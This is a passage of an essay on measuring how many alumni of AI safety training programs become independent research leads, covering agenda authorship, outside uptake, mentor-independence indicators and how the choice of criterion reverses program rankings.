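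Long author lists are harder to interpret. The interpretability review lists most of its authors next to colleagues from the same employer, so McGrath's place at the end is not evidence of seniority. A report signed only by a company has no author order to analyze, and an agenda that a company keeps to itself leaves no public record.

Many forum posts have a single author, so it is clear whom to credit, but these studies would not have included them because they drew on journal articles and conference papers. Such posts matter in AI safety, and Sharkey and colleagues cite several from the Alignment Forum, including one co-written by Bloom. Some authors use pseudonyms, which the program may have to match to its alumni.

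### A rule for agenda-defining work

An evaluator could use this wording:

An alumnus counts if, within 24 months of the program's end, they published a work that names a problem in AI safety, explains what would count as progress on it, and sets out at least three questions that other researchers could start on without further instructions. These must take up most of the work. Papers, preprints, company reports and forum posts all qualify, but assignments for the program do not. The alumnus must be the sole author, or two co-authors must separately confirm that the alumnus chose most of the problems. A contribution statement that credits only the alumnus with conceiving the work can replace both confirmations. A place in the author list or a statement from the former mentor is not enough. On the day of the count, the alumnus must also be doing or directing research on at least one of the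 questions. If the evaluator cannot find out who chose the problems, they mark the alumnus "unknown".

If a work has only two authors, the other author's confirmation is enough, unless that author is the former mentor. The minimum of three questions is a judgment call, and two coders should test it on a sample of works before anyone uses it. They will probably disagree most about reviews, because a good summary of past research often mentions gaps without explaining how to fill them.

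The requirement for current research excludes people who write agendas but do no work on them. The ban on assignments matters because an agenda takes little effort to write, and a program could otherwise raise its count by having every fellow post one in the final week. The rule doesn't test an agenda's quality, so a list of bad questions would pass. Sole authorship doesn't prove independence either, since a former mentor may have suggested the problems in conversation.

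This rule favors programs that train Connectors and theorists, teach people to write for other researchers, and send alumni to universities and nonprofits that publish their plans. Few alumni of programs that produce strong experimenters will count as leads, since experimenters may choose and direct their own projects for years without publishing a list of problems for other researchers. Programs that send people to AI companies will also do badly if those companies keep their research plans private.

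## Setting an agenda that others adopt

An alumnus could pass the authorship rule with an agenda that nobody else ever works on. The adoption criterion also requires uptake, meaning that people who neither wrote the agenda nor report to its author work on it.

The main argument for this criterion is that it applies regardless of job title, employer or funding source. A professor, a Member of Technical Staff and someone who posts on a forum under a pseudonym all qualify in the same way, by setting problems that other people choose to work on. The criterion is also hard to game. A program can have every fellow write an agenda, or appoint its own alumni as mentors, but it can't easily persuade researchers elsewhere to spend a year on a problem that doesn't interest them. And if the field needs more lines of research, as Kidd argued, then other researchers adopting someone's agenda is good evidence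 that the person has started one.

The drawback is that this takes a lot of work, since an evaluator has to find the people who adopted each agenda and check how they are connected to its author.

### Counting uptake

An evaluator can count uptake in four steps:

1. Identify the document that set out the agenda and the people who chose its problems. These people are the originators, and the evidence for their role is the same as for authorship.
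2. List later works that cite the document or use the agenda's name, along with any teams that describe the agenda as theirs.
3. Remove everything by the originators and by their co-authors, employees and students, including fellows they have mentored.
4. Count the remaining teams whose research tries to answer one of the agenda's questions or depends on its methods.

The third step is stricter than the definition, because a co-author doesn't necessarily report to the originator. It will exclude a few real adopters, but it is hard to tell whether a regular collaborator chose the agenda or went along with a colleague. The evaluator should consider the relationship as it was when the work began. Otherwise an originator who later hired three adopters would lose credit for attracting them.

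The fourth step counts teams rather than papers because one enthusiastic group can write five papers. A team that tests the agenda's central claim and rejects it should also count, since its members thought the problem was worth their time.

In an invented example, 60 later works cite an agenda. The agenda's originators wrote or co-wrote 26 of them, and their co-authors, employees and students wrote another nine. Of the 25 works by outsiders, 16 mention the agenda only as background. The other nine come from four teams. An evaluator could therefore report 60, 25, nine or four, but only four is the number of outside groups that adopted the agenda.

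### Citations, teams, funders and surveys

Citations by outsiders are the easiest measure to collect, but most of them may be passing mentions. Ready-made citation statistics are worse because they usually include citations from colleagues. For example, MATS gives an h-index of 5 for its alumnus Jesse Hoogland. This means that five of his papers have at least five citations each, but it doesn't show how many of those citations came from people he works with.

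Another team's statement in a research plan or hiring notice that it is pursuing the agenda is better evidence, because the team has committed staff to it. But many teams never publish such a statement, and some may put a fashionable name on work they were already doing.

A funder's call for proposals can name an agenda before any outside researchers have worked on it. The call is therefore a useful early sign that others will adopt the agenda, though it is also partly why they do. In the 2024 interviews by yams and colleagues, funders of independent researchers said they would prefer more proposals on a few promising existing directions to many speculative new agendas. Their examples of existing directions were calls from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the agendas of MATS mentors. An evaluator who counts both a call and the papers written in response to it counts the same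 influence twice.

Finally, an agenda may have an entry in a published survey of the field. The best known is annual, and its third and latest edition is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a project of the research group Arb Research. For a typical agenda, it gives a summary, some of the people involved, the funders, recent works, and an estimate of staff in full-time equivalents.

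The staff estimates are very rough. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's entry on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, names three people and estimates 2 to 20 staff. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) estimated "1000+" staff for "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's outputs through training, and the estimate a year later was more than 500. Both figures are minimums, so they don't show whether the number of people rose or fell.

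The reviewers say they are not specialists in most of the topics, spent about two hours on each entry in 2025, and used only public information. A commenter from AE Studio, a company with its own entry, reported that the links to its three listed works were correct but that a language model appeared to have invented the titles. An evaluator should therefore open every work on a list before counting it.

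An entry in the survey doesn't prove that others have adopted an agenda either. The 2024 edition listed the agendas of single organizations, which may have had no outside adopters. The 2025 edition groups works by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". It calls iterative alignment "leaderless", and nobody should get credit for originating an agenda like that. The survey is most useful in the second step of the count, as a list of works to check.

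### Developmental interpretability and Timaeus

Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms inside a model during training, whereas most interpretability research examines the model afterward. According to Timaeus, a nonprofit that launched in October 2023 to work on this approach, the key idea is that learning is organized around phase transitions, relatively sudden changes in how the network works. Researchers who could detect and understand these changes might be able to catch dangerous capabilities or values as they form. The approach draws on singular learning theory, a mathematical subject founded by Sumio Watanabe. At launch, Timaeus's founders said the strongest criticism they knew of was that nobody had yet shown how common phase transitions are, or whether they are a good target for alignment research.

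The first question for an evaluator is who originated the agenda, and sources disagree about this for developmental interpretability. MATS's *Jesse Hoogland* says that Hoogland, who attended MATS in the winter of 2022–23, founded Timaeus and "developed the developmental interpretability research agenda". But when Timaeus launched with Hoogland as executive director, it credited Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, with establishing the agenda.

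Elsewhere on its page, MATS says the agenda resulted from two conferences that Hoogland helped organize. This can't be quite right, because the second conference took place in November 2023, after Timaeus had announced that it was working on developmental interpretability.

Timaeus's account deserves more weight than MATS's, since organizations rarely give their own director's credit to someone else. Still, Murfet may have supplied the mathematical direction while Hoogland chose many of the problems for AI safety. Asking Murfet which problems Hoogland chose would help establish this. The surveys can't settle it, because the 2024 edition lists both men among five people, and the 2025 entry, *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, lists only Hoogland.

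The staff estimate went from "10+?" in 2024 to between 10 and 50 in 2025, but the apparent increase may not mean that more people took up Timaeus's agenda. The 2024 entry covered that agenda, while the 2025 entry covers the wider category of research on learning dynamics.

The works listed in the 2025 entry are more informative. The table sorts 12 of them by their authors and titles.

| Authors and title | Works | Does it count as uptake? |
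|---|---|---|
| Hoogland or Murfet is an author | 5 | No |
| Outside author, title names developmental interpretability | 1 | Probably not, because it is a review of existing research |
| Outside authors, title names learning coefficients | 1 | Possibly |
| Outside authors, title names neither | 5 | Only if the text shows that the agenda shaped the research |

None of the staff and collaborators Timaeus named when it launched wrote or co-wrote any of the seven outside works. An evaluator would also have to check everyone Timaeus hired or worked with later.

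The review, by Ihor Kendiukhov, shows that someone outside Timaeus found the agenda worth describing, but summarizing research on a problem isn't the same as working on it. The best candidate for outside work on the agenda is a paper by Max Hennick and Matthias Dellago on learning coefficients, a concept from singular learning theory, but they may have taken the concept from the mathematics without any influence from Timaeus. The other five works concern subjects such as how models generalize, which many people study for their own reasons.

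So the list may contain only one clear candidate for uptake, though it seems to show seven outside works. It covers about a year and isn't exhaustive, so there may well be others. Timaeus gave outsiders a chance to take up the agenda by publishing a software package for its methods, with introductory notebooks, and by giving talks at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator could search for papers that use the package.

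Another candidate appears in the final report on one of Timaeus's grants. Hoogland (2026) wrote that Timaeus had planned to detect backdoors, hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers, but never built a detector. Somebody else "independently" proposed and completed a similar project using a closely related technique. Other researchers also independently took up some of the key ideas in a second planned project, which made that project less valuable.

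"Independently" might mean that these people read Timaeus's work and then did their own research, which is uptake, or that they had the same idea without reading it, in which case Timaeus shouldn't get credit. The evaluator would have to check their citations or ask them.

If the rule required two outside teams to adopt an agenda, Hoogland would stay "unknown" until someone had checked his role with Murfet and confirmed two adopters, though he could well pass. MATS could get credit for at most one lead from Timaeus's founding team, because Hoogland's biography is the only one in the launch announcement that mentions MATS. Murfet could be the agenda's main originator and still not count toward any program's total in this comparison. MATS alumni who later joined the research would be adopters and would need other evidence to count as leads.

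Some of these ideas might have appeared without Timaeus, which matters to a funder who wants to know how much difference a grant made. Part of that difference was timing. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson, 2025), Hoogland says that early money from Manifund, a charitable funding platform, let the team start "months earlier than we otherwise would have". But as with grants, the count depends on who leads research now.

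### Problems with judging people by uptake

The most obvious problem is that adoption takes a long time. Suppose an alumna publishes an agenda a year after her program, an outside team starts on it six months later, and that team needs a year to finish a paper. The first evidence of uptake would appear 30 months after her program, so a 24-month observation window would miss it. Recent cohorts would score close to zero however good they were.

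Some agendas spread much faster. One is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow antisocial task starts to misbehave in general. The 2025 reviewers say this new agenda "quickly led to a stream of exciting work", and they list 17 outputs. Speed probably depends partly on how easily outsiders can run the experiments. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task takes much less preparation than learning a branch of mathematics, so measuring adoption over a short window would favor agendas that are easy to start on.

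A window of 36 months is a reasonable compromise. An evaluator counting in October 2026 would include cohorts that finished by October 2023 and mark alumni of later cohorts "too early" instead of "no". A funder comparing newer programs will need another criterion.

When several people originate an agenda together, an evaluator should count everyone who chose a substantial part of the problems, rather than split one credit among them, because the evaluator is counting people. The number of distinct agendas should appear next to the number of people. If two programs each trained one originator, both can count their own alumnus, but a total for the field should list the agenda only once.

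Funding is harder to account for, because a well-funded agenda can spread whatever its merit. According to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), Timaeus began as a planned six-month project with $143,000 and received two grants totaling $3.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. In June 2026 it announced a merger into Resolution, a new organization that also includes researchers from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the grant includes a small budget for funding other groups' research.

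Staff who report to the originators don't count as uptake, however many there are. Outside groups that Resolution pays are harder to classify, because they choose to apply but might study another topic if the money were for that instead. Their work should go in a separate column, along with work funded through a call that names the agenda. If nearly all the uptake is in that column, funders may have set the direction more than the originators did.

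Even uptake without any such funding doesn't show that the agenda is good. The 2024 reviewers warned that "activity is not the same as progress". But an independent research lead can lead others into a dead end and still be a lead. A funder who also cares about quality should ask specialists to judge the agenda separately. Praise from specialists isn't uptake, though. Richardson mentions that two respected researchers, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, endorsed developmental interpretability, but an endorsement takes far less commitment than a research project.

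Private research causes the opposite error, because outsiders can't adopt an agenda that stays inside an AI company, even if half the company's safety researchers work on it. Other teams in the company could count as adopters if they don't report to the originator and their heads confirm in writing that the teams chose the agenda themselves. If the company won't confirm anything, the evaluator should mark the alumnus "unknown". Many company agendas become public, so the evaluator shouldn't assume that every alumnus at a company needs this exception.

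### A rule for adoption

An evaluator could use this wording:

An alumnus counts if they originated or co-originated an AI safety research agenda and at least two outside teams took it up within 36 months of the program's end. A co-originator must have chosen a substantial part of the problems, and someone other than the former mentor must confirm this. The alumnus must still be doing or directing research on the agenda on the day of the count. An outside team can be one person, and no member may have been a co-author, employee, student or fellow of an originator in the two years before the team's work began. The team must have released research that tries to answer one of the agenda's questions or depends on its methods, and the agenda must be confirmed as their source, in the text or by the team. Passing citations, reviews, endorsements, funders' calls and survey entries are not enough.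 Teams funded by an originator's organization, or through a call that names the agenda, go in a separate column. Alumni who have not had the full 36 months are marked "too early", and those whose role or adopters cannot be established are marked "unknown".

The minimum of two teams is a judgment call. A single team might include a friend of the originator or have chosen the same agenda by coincidence, while requiring five teams would exclude almost everyone in a young field. The two-year limit on past collaboration is also arbitrary, but without a limit, an originator who had worked with many people would have few potential adopters who counted as outsiders.

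This rule favors older programs and programs that admit people with their own ideas and give them room to pursue them. It also favors Connectors who publish their problems, release tools and organize meetings where others can learn the methods. Programs that place fellows on their mentors' existing agendas will produce many adopters and few originators, so they will do worse under this rule, even though funders said in 2024 that they wanted more people to work on existing directions.

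## Testing independence from the former mentor

Someone could meet all five criteria while still working on a former mentor's research program. For example, a mentor might outline a project and suggest that an alumnus apply for the funding. The alumnus wins the grant, hires and supervises two junior researchers, and publishes the mentor's list of open problems under his own name. Outside teams then start work on those problems. He looks like a lead by all five criteria, although the mentor chose everything his team studied.

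Under the rules proposed so far, the mentor's word doesn't count as proof, and under some of them the evaluator has to find out from colleagues who chose the problems. But colleagues may not know, and some won't reply. A test based on published work would avoid both difficulties. Van den Besselaar and Sandström designed such a test, an indicator that compares a researcher's papers with those of the former PhD supervisor.

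### Four signs of independence

The indicator has four parts, each between 0 and 1. Two describe the supervisor's place in the researcher's co-author network, where each co-author is a point and a line joins any two who have written a paper together.

- I1 is the supervisor's eigenvector centrality in that network. People have high centrality if they have written with others who are themselves well connected. The researcher is at the center of the network and always has a value of 1, so a supervisor with a value near 1 is almost as central to it as the researcher.
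- I2 is the supervisor's clustering coefficient, which is the share of pairs among the supervisor's co-authors in the network who have also written with each other. A value near 1 means that the supervisor belongs to one close group and has little to do with the researcher's other collaborations. A high I2 therefore suggests independence, whereas a high I1 suggests dependence.
- I3 is the share of the researcher's papers that the supervisor did not co-write.
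- I4 is the share of the researcher's topics in which the supervisor is not active.

I4 takes the most work, because someone has to decide what a topic is. Van den Besselaar and Sandström group papers by the references they share, on the assumption that people who study the same problem cite much of the same literature. The similarity between papers *i* and *j* is

F / √(Si × Sj)

where F is the number of references the papers have in common, and Si and Sj are the lengths of their reference lists. If a paper with 40 references and another with 90 share 12 of them, their similarity is 12 / √3,600 = 12 / 60 = 0.2. Identical lists would give 1, and lists with nothing in common would give 0.

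An algorithm then groups similar papers into clusters, and each cluster counts as a topic. A topic belongs to the researcher alone if the supervisor has no papers in it. The comparison includes papers the supervisor published in the ten years before the researcher's PhD, which helps to show who worked on a topic first. Supervisors occasionally follow a former student into a new topic, and that overlap doesn't show that the student is dependent.

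The overall score is

((1 − I1) + I2 + I3 + 2 × I4) / 4

The formula subtracts I1 from 1 because low centrality suggests independence. Van den Besselaar and Sandström count I4 twice because they say it ranges only from 0 to 0.5. But by their own definition, I4 reaches 1 if the supervisor has never worked on any of the researcher's topics. Once I4 passes 0.5, the score can exceed 1, up to a maximum of 1.25.

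### Two professors and two who left

Van den Besselaar and Sandström calculated the score for two pairs of researchers, RA with RB and RC with RD. The members of each pair worked in the same specialty, and research managers had considered all four very talented at the start of their careers.

| Researcher | I1 | I2 | I3 | I4 | Calculation | Score | Later career |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
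| RC | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.50 | (0.96 + 0.76 + 0.83 + 1.00) / 4 | 0.89 | Professor |
| RA | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.43 | (0.91 + 0.43 + 0.83 + 0.86) / 4 | 0.76 | Professor |
| RD | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.00 | (0.72 + 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.00) / 4 | 0.33 | Industry |
| RB | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.14 | (0.09 + 0.11 + 0.04 + 0.28) / 4 | 0.13 | Industry |

RB wrote only two papers without her supervisor. They form her one separate topic, which provides more than half of her score because topics count double. Her score also depends on how finely the algorithm divides the papers into topics. With broader topics, the share that are her own rises from 0.14 to 0.25 and her score rises from 0.13 to 0.19, but the ranking of the four researchers doesn't change.

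RD is the most useful case for someone writing a counting rule. A quarter of RD's papers had neither supervisor as an author, so RD would easily pass a test that required one paper without the supervisor, like the European Research Council's example. But all of those papers were on topics where the supervisors were also active. RD's two supervisors never wrote a paper together, so RD might have been doing original work that connected their fields. Van den Besselaar and Sandström found, however, that the supervisors had been publishing on these topics for years before RD started. This suggests dependence but doesn't prove it, since people can bring their own questions to an old topic.

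In both pairs, the person who left academia was cited more than the one who became a professor, so citations can't explain who became a professor, but independence might. *Independent researchers progress further* (2019), a news item from Sandström's university, KTH, gives the members of each pair similar citation scores, but the original paper reports a much higher impact for those who left.

Still, this is very little evidence. If independence had nothing to do with careers, the more independent person would still have become the professor in both pairs one time in four. Becoming a professor is also an imperfect measure of leading research, because RB and RD could have gone on to run groups in industry. A proper validation would compare many researchers' scores with what their colleagues say about who chose the problems. Van den Besselaar and Sandström call their paper a proof of concept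 and want a large test of whether the score predicts success. In the KTH article, Sandström suggests that the indicator could be valuable when researchers apply for the title of docent, which seems premature for a measure tried on four people.

### Later versions and alternatives

The 2022 follow-up, *What is researcher independence and how can it be measured?*, concludes that independence scores can be calculated on a large scale with data from Scopus, a database of publications. It also suggests measuring other kinds of independence, such as whether a researcher can set up a new laboratory or find collaborators by working abroad. Calculating scores on a larger scale is progress, but it doesn't establish that people with high scores choose their own problems.

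In seminar slides titled *Latent variables, measurement models and bibliometric data*, van den Besselaar (2024) gives a simpler score, the plain average of the four parts, with I1 still reversed, so it can't exceed 1. Topics are now the themes that Scopus assigns to papers. With the original topic shares, this formula gives RC 0.76, RA 0.65, RD 0.33 and RB about 0.1, the same order as before. Van den Besselaar argues that nobody can observe independence directly, as with political orientation, so an average of several imperfect signs is better than a single sign such as one paper without the supervisor.

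Another approach is to compare texts instead of references. *Research independence* (2024) covers 42,630 French doctoral theses in science and engineering. An algorithm compared each thesis abstract with the abstracts of papers the supervisor published around the same time, and the student's independence was 1 minus the similarity of the closest match. One professor's student wrote about marine organisms that grow on offshore structures. The closest of the professor's papers had a similarity of 0.848, so the student's independence was 0.152. Another student of the same professor wrote about the buckling of pressurized tubes and scored 0.058, because the professor had a paper on inflatable tubes. The student was not an author of that paper, and the one paper they had written together was much less similar to the thesis, so a count of joint papers would not have shown how close the student's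 subject was to the professor's.

Text comparison could work for forum posts, which often have few references. But a mentor with many papers is more likely to have at least one that resembles the student's work, as *Research independence* acknowledges. A close match also doesn't show whose idea the subject was.

Co-authorship alone is simpler to measure. Rosenfeld and Maksimov (2022), in *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?*, followed 3,401 computer scientists who published for at least five years after their PhDs. About 57% stopped writing with their advisors almost immediately, 34% stopped gradually over about five years, and 9% continued. After five years, the first group had a mean h-index of 24, compared with 22 and 20 for the other two groups. However, Zhu Han, one of the world's most cited researchers, has written almost 50 papers with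 his PhD advisor. Rosenfeld and Maksimov point out that advisors can also give informal advice without becoming co-authors. A mentor could steer a project without being listed as a co-author, or be listed after leaving all the decisions to someone else.

In *ALIS*, Dey, Mathur and colleagues (2023) score researchers by who cites them. According to BITS Pilani, the university of one of the score's developers, it combines three shares of a researcher's citations: those from outside their academic family tree of supervisors and students, those from outside their community of colleagues and fellow students, and those from anyone other than the researcher. The team calculated the score for 100 real authors and 10,000 simulated ones. It could help an evaluator measure uptake, since it removes citations from people close to the author. It is less useful as a test of independence, because strangers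 can cite a paper whose question came from the author's mentor.

The researchers most distant from their mentors aren't necessarily the most successful, although all these methods treat distance as a sign of independence. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than 500,000 mentor-mentee pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. Mentees had the most citations when their topics were moderately far from their mentors'. Highly cited mentees who overtook their mentors tended to start at the edge of the mentor's work before developing their own topics. Mentees who shared more collaborators with their mentors also had more citations. The study leaves out people who tried to become independent early and then quit academia, and it measures impact rather than leadership. Still, it gives evaluators good reason not to reject candidates just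 for working near a mentor's subject or with the mentor's collaborators.

Even a perfect measure of distance from a former mentor would miss part of what experts mean by independence. In *The gendered nature of independence in the context of research funding*, Schiffbaenker, Haas and Holzinger (2022) interviewed reviewers for a prestigious European grant and identified five ways they understood independence, only two of which were directly about the applicant's relationship with a supervisor.

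### Why the score does not suit recent alumni

Van den Besselaar and Sandström looked at careers up to about nine years after the PhD. An evaluator of AI safety programs may have only the 24 months after a 12-week fellowship to examine, and many alumni will have published one or two papers by then.

With so few papers, the score is close to meaningless. Suppose an alumna has published only one paper, written with her mentor and a colleague. All three are coauthors, so I1 and I2 are both 1. She has no papers or topics of her own, so I3 and I4 are both 0. Her score is (0 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25, almost twice RB's, although she has published nothing without her mentor.

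She then writes a second paper with two new colleagues, on a topic her mentor has never studied. I1 falls to 0.64, I2 stays at 1, and I3 and I4 rise to 0.5. Her score rises to about 0.7, close to that of RA, who had years to build a separate body of work. The mentor may have suggested the second paper. Van den Besselaar and Sandström warn that their method for finding topics does not work on small sets of papers.

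The calculation can't be done if the mentor never co-wrote anything with her, because the mentor is then missing from her network and has no clustering coefficient. An evaluator who used 1 for the missing coefficient would give her a score 0.25 higher than one who used 0. The mentor's absence from her network isn't evidence of independence, since a mentor may have met her every week without becoming an author.

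The topic measure is less reliable for forum posts. An evaluator could treat a post's links as its references, but there would often be very few. If two posts have three links each and share only one, to a well-known essay, their similarity is 1 / √9 = 0.33. That is higher than the 0.2 for the two papers with 12 references in common, even though the posts may be about different problems.

Many alumni also have several former mentors, such as a PhD supervisor, a fellowship mentor and a co-mentor. Van den Besselaar and Sandström recommend including all supervisors, and for RD they suggest merging two supervisors into one. This is sensible, but each added mentor makes overlap more likely, and an alumnus with three prolific mentors in a small field could struggle to find a topic that none of them had worked on. The evaluator should include everyone who regularly supervised the alumnus's research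 and leave out anyone who only attended occasional meetings.

### One project is enough

A simpler test is to look for one substantial project whose question and co-authors did not come from a former mentor. The evaluator can add the following clause to any of the five criteria:

The research that meets the criterion must include at least one project that the alumnus started after the program and any extension, and completed within the observation window. The project must have taken at least six months of one person's full-time work. No former mentor may have proposed its question, chosen the people who worked on it, or been an author. A paper, preprint, company report or forum post can show that the project is complete. To show where the question came from, the evaluator needs either a dated plan that explains its origin or a statement from a collaborator who does not work for any former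 mentor. If neither exists, the evaluator marks the alumnus "unknown".

The first sentence keeps someone from qualifying as an independent lead through an unrelated side project. Without that sentence, the team head whose mentor still tells her what to study could pass by writing one paper of her own while her team kept working on the mentor's problems.

An alumna can stay in her mentor's field. If the mentor studies how models deceive people, a new question she comes up with about deception counts as hers, but one she takes from the mentor's published list of open problems counts as the mentor's, however well she answers it. She can also work with people she met through the mentor or during the program, as long as working with them was her decision. This matters because programs bring future colleagues together, as MATS did for the founders of Apollo Research.

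A mentor who knows the limit on authorship can easily get around it by staying off the paper. Van den Besselaar and Sandström criticize the European Research Council's example for the same reason. The evaluator therefore needs evidence of who came up with the research question, as well as the list of authors. A former mentor who says the idea was the alumnus's own may just be being generous. If the mentor claims the idea, the evaluator should ask someone else who was there.

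Requiring only one project is a low bar, and the six-month figure is a judgment call. Requiring two substantial projects would exclude many recent alumni who do choose their own problems, since few have had time to finish two. The clause tests only independence from the mentor, so the alumnus still has to meet the main criterion.

### When an alumna leads inside her mentor's team

The hardest case is somebody who joins a former mentor's team and becomes a lead there. In an invented example, an alumna joins her mentor's team at an AI company and after a year heads a group of four. She chooses the group's research questions, including one that the mentor thought was a waste of time, and decides when the results are ready. The mentor manages her, hired two of the four, and is an author on most of the team's papers because the team always lists its head.

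Her published record makes her look almost completely dependent on the mentor. Suppose she has ten papers, the mentor is an author on eight, and they share every topic. With an I1 of 0.9 and an I2 of 0.15, her score is (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 + 0) / 4, or about 0.11, which is lower than RB's. She also fails the simple test, because the mentor selected some of her colleagues and signs the papers.

If a lead fails this test because her former mentor is now her manager, the result could well be a false negative. A colleague who trained elsewhere would pass in the same job under the same manager, because the manager never mentored him. But the mentor's position still has to count, because outsiders can rarely tell whether the mentor has handed over the decisions for good or approves her choices only while they suit the team. Her juniors would probably also name the mentor as someone who could turn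 their projects down.

The best solution is to list her in a separate column for people who lead within a former mentor's team. She doesn't count toward the main total, but readers can see that she isn't an ordinary "no". The evaluator should also ask two members of her group, separately, who chose their last project and what happened when she and the mentor disagreed. The question she pursued against the mentor's advice is good evidence that she directs the work, and the evaluator should record it next to her name. She can pass the ordinary test later if the mentor leaves and her group completes a project of its own, or if she takes her questions to another employer and completes a project there.

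## How the choice of rule changes counts and rankings

A funder who asks which training program is best at producing research leads can get a different answer from each of the five criteria. A rank reversal occurs when changing only the rule changes which of two programs comes out ahead. This can happen even if everyone applies the rules perfectly.

In an invented example, program A has 200 alumni, B has 40 and C has 80. An evaluator applies all five rules, each with the test of independence from the former mentor, and finds these leads:

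| Criterion | A (200 alumni) | B (40 alumni) | C (80 alumni) | Order by rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | 8 (4%) | 6 (15%) | 9 (11.3%) | B, C, A |
| Team | 20 (10%) | 2 (5%) | 6 (7.5%) | A, C, B |
| Supervision | 30 (15%) | 4 (10%) | 16 (20%) | C, A, B |
| Authorship | 6 (3%) | 3 (7.5%) | 2 (2.5%) | B, A, C |
| Adoption | 4 (2%) | 2 (5%) | 1 (1.3%) | B, A, C |

Each program ranks first under at least one rule. Program B has the highest rate under the grants, authorship and adoption rules, program A under the teams rule, and program C under the supervision rule. The ranking by grants is the reverse of the ranking by teams.

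The programs could easily differ in this way if A sent most of its alumni to AI companies, B to universities and C to employers that hire many juniors. Each director could then truthfully tell a funder that their program is the best at producing leads, by choosing the criterion that favors it.

### Counts, rates and costs

Ranking by raw count changes the order again, putting A first on every criterion except grants, where C has nine leads and A has eight. A ranks so high mostly because it is five times the size of B. It is reasonable to ask how many leads came out of each program, but the answer is a poor guide to how likely a given alumnus is to become one.

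A rate answers that question, but a program can raise its rate by admitting fewer people. If B had admitted only 20 of its 40 alumni, including all six grant holders, its rate on grants would have doubled from 15% to 30% without adding any leads to the field.

Funders also care about cost. Suppose program A cost $10 million and programs B and C cost $4 million each. The cost per grant holder is then about $1.25 million at A, $667,000 at B and $444,000 at C. The grant criterion now gives three different rankings: C, B, A by cost per grant holder; B, C, A by rate; and C, A, B by count. Cost per lead is probably the most relevant measure for a funder's decision, but it includes alumni who would have become leads without the program.

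### Combining the criteria

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose between the criteria could count anyone who meets at least one of them, but the table above gives only a range for each total because it doesn't show how many people meet several. At A, the total would be 30 if the 30 supervisors include everyone who qualified in any other way, and 8 + 20 + 30 + 6 + 4 = 68 if nobody met two criteria. The same reasoning gives 6 to 17 people at B and 16 to 34 at C. As rates, these are 15% to 34% for A, 15% to 42.5% for B and 20% to 42.5% for C, so the three could rank in any order.

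Some of the overlap is predictable. Most team heads will also pass the supervision rule if their teams include juniors, and someone whose agenda others adopt has usually written it down. If this were true of all of them, the maximum would fall to 44 at A, 13 at B and 27 at C. Any of the three could still come first, at 22%, 32.5% and 33.8% respectively. The evaluator therefore has to keep a record of which criteria each person meets. Here is one set of records that fits the totals:

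| Criteria met | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | 13 | 3 | 13 |
| Exactly two | 19 | 4 | 6 |
| Exactly three | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Exactly four | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **At least one** | 37 (18.5%) | 9 (22.5%) | 22 (27.5%) |
| **At least two** | 24 (12%) | 6 (15%) | 9 (11.3%) |

The order is C, B, A when a lead must meet at least one criterion, and B, A, C when a lead must meet at least two. C drops from first to last because 13 of its 22 people meet only one criterion, and eight of those 13 are supervisors.

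The "at least one" rule also includes the false positives of all five criteria. The "at least two" rule removes many of them, but it can count the same evidence twice. Suppose that 16 of A's 24 people head a team, supervise the juniors on it and meet no other criterion. A seventeenth has written an agenda that others adopted and meets no other criterion. Each of these 17 people has shown only one kind of leadership, but it satisfies two criteria.

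The evaluator could instead sort the criteria into three groups (grants, teams and supervision, authorship and adoption) and require evidence from two. If four people at C and one at B also qualified only as team heads and supervisors, and another at B only for an agenda that others adopted, the totals would be 7 for A (3.5%), 4 for B (10%) and 5 for C (6.3%). By percentage, the order is now B, C, A. This rule is easier to defend than a plain "at least two", but it may exclude people at AI companies who direct excellent research without applying for grants or publishing an agenda.

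Weighted points look more flexible. The evaluator assigns points to each criterion, adds up the points a program's alumni earn, and divides by the number of alumni. Overlap between criteria no longer affects the score, because each criterion a person meets adds the same points whether or not they meet others.

| Points for grant, team, supervision, authorship, adoption | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
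| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.340 | 0.425 | 0.425 | B and C tie, then A |
| 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 0.410 | 0.600 | 0.475 | B, C, A |
| 1, 2, 3, 1, 1 | 0.740 | 0.675 | 0.900 | C, A, B |
| 1, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 0.740 | 0.625 | 0.725 | A, C, B |

A funder who wants new lines of research might choose the weights in the second row, and one who is worried about the shortage of supervisors might choose those in the third. A good reason to give team heads five points is harder to find, but A's director might propose it after seeing that it improves A's ranking. A point total also doesn't show how many leads a program produced. With equal weights, one alumna who meets four criteria adds as many points as four alumni who meet one each, although a funder who wants more leads would much rather have the four.

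### How much of the order is chance

B ranks first on adoption because of two people. If one of them had taken a different job, B's rate would have been 2.5%, barely above A's 2%. One person changes B's rate by 2.5 percentage points, compared with half a point at A.

An interval around each rate shows how much it might owe to luck. The textbook version, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of alumni, works badly for rare outcomes. For B on adoption, it runs from −1.8% to 11.8%, and no program can have a negative rate. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

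(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With p = 0.05 and n = 40, the formula gives (0.098 ± 0.083) / 1.096, which is 1.4% to 16.5%. A's interval is 0.8% to 5.0% and C's is 0.2% to 6.7%. If we calculated intervals this way for many programs, about 95% of the intervals would contain their program's underlying rate.

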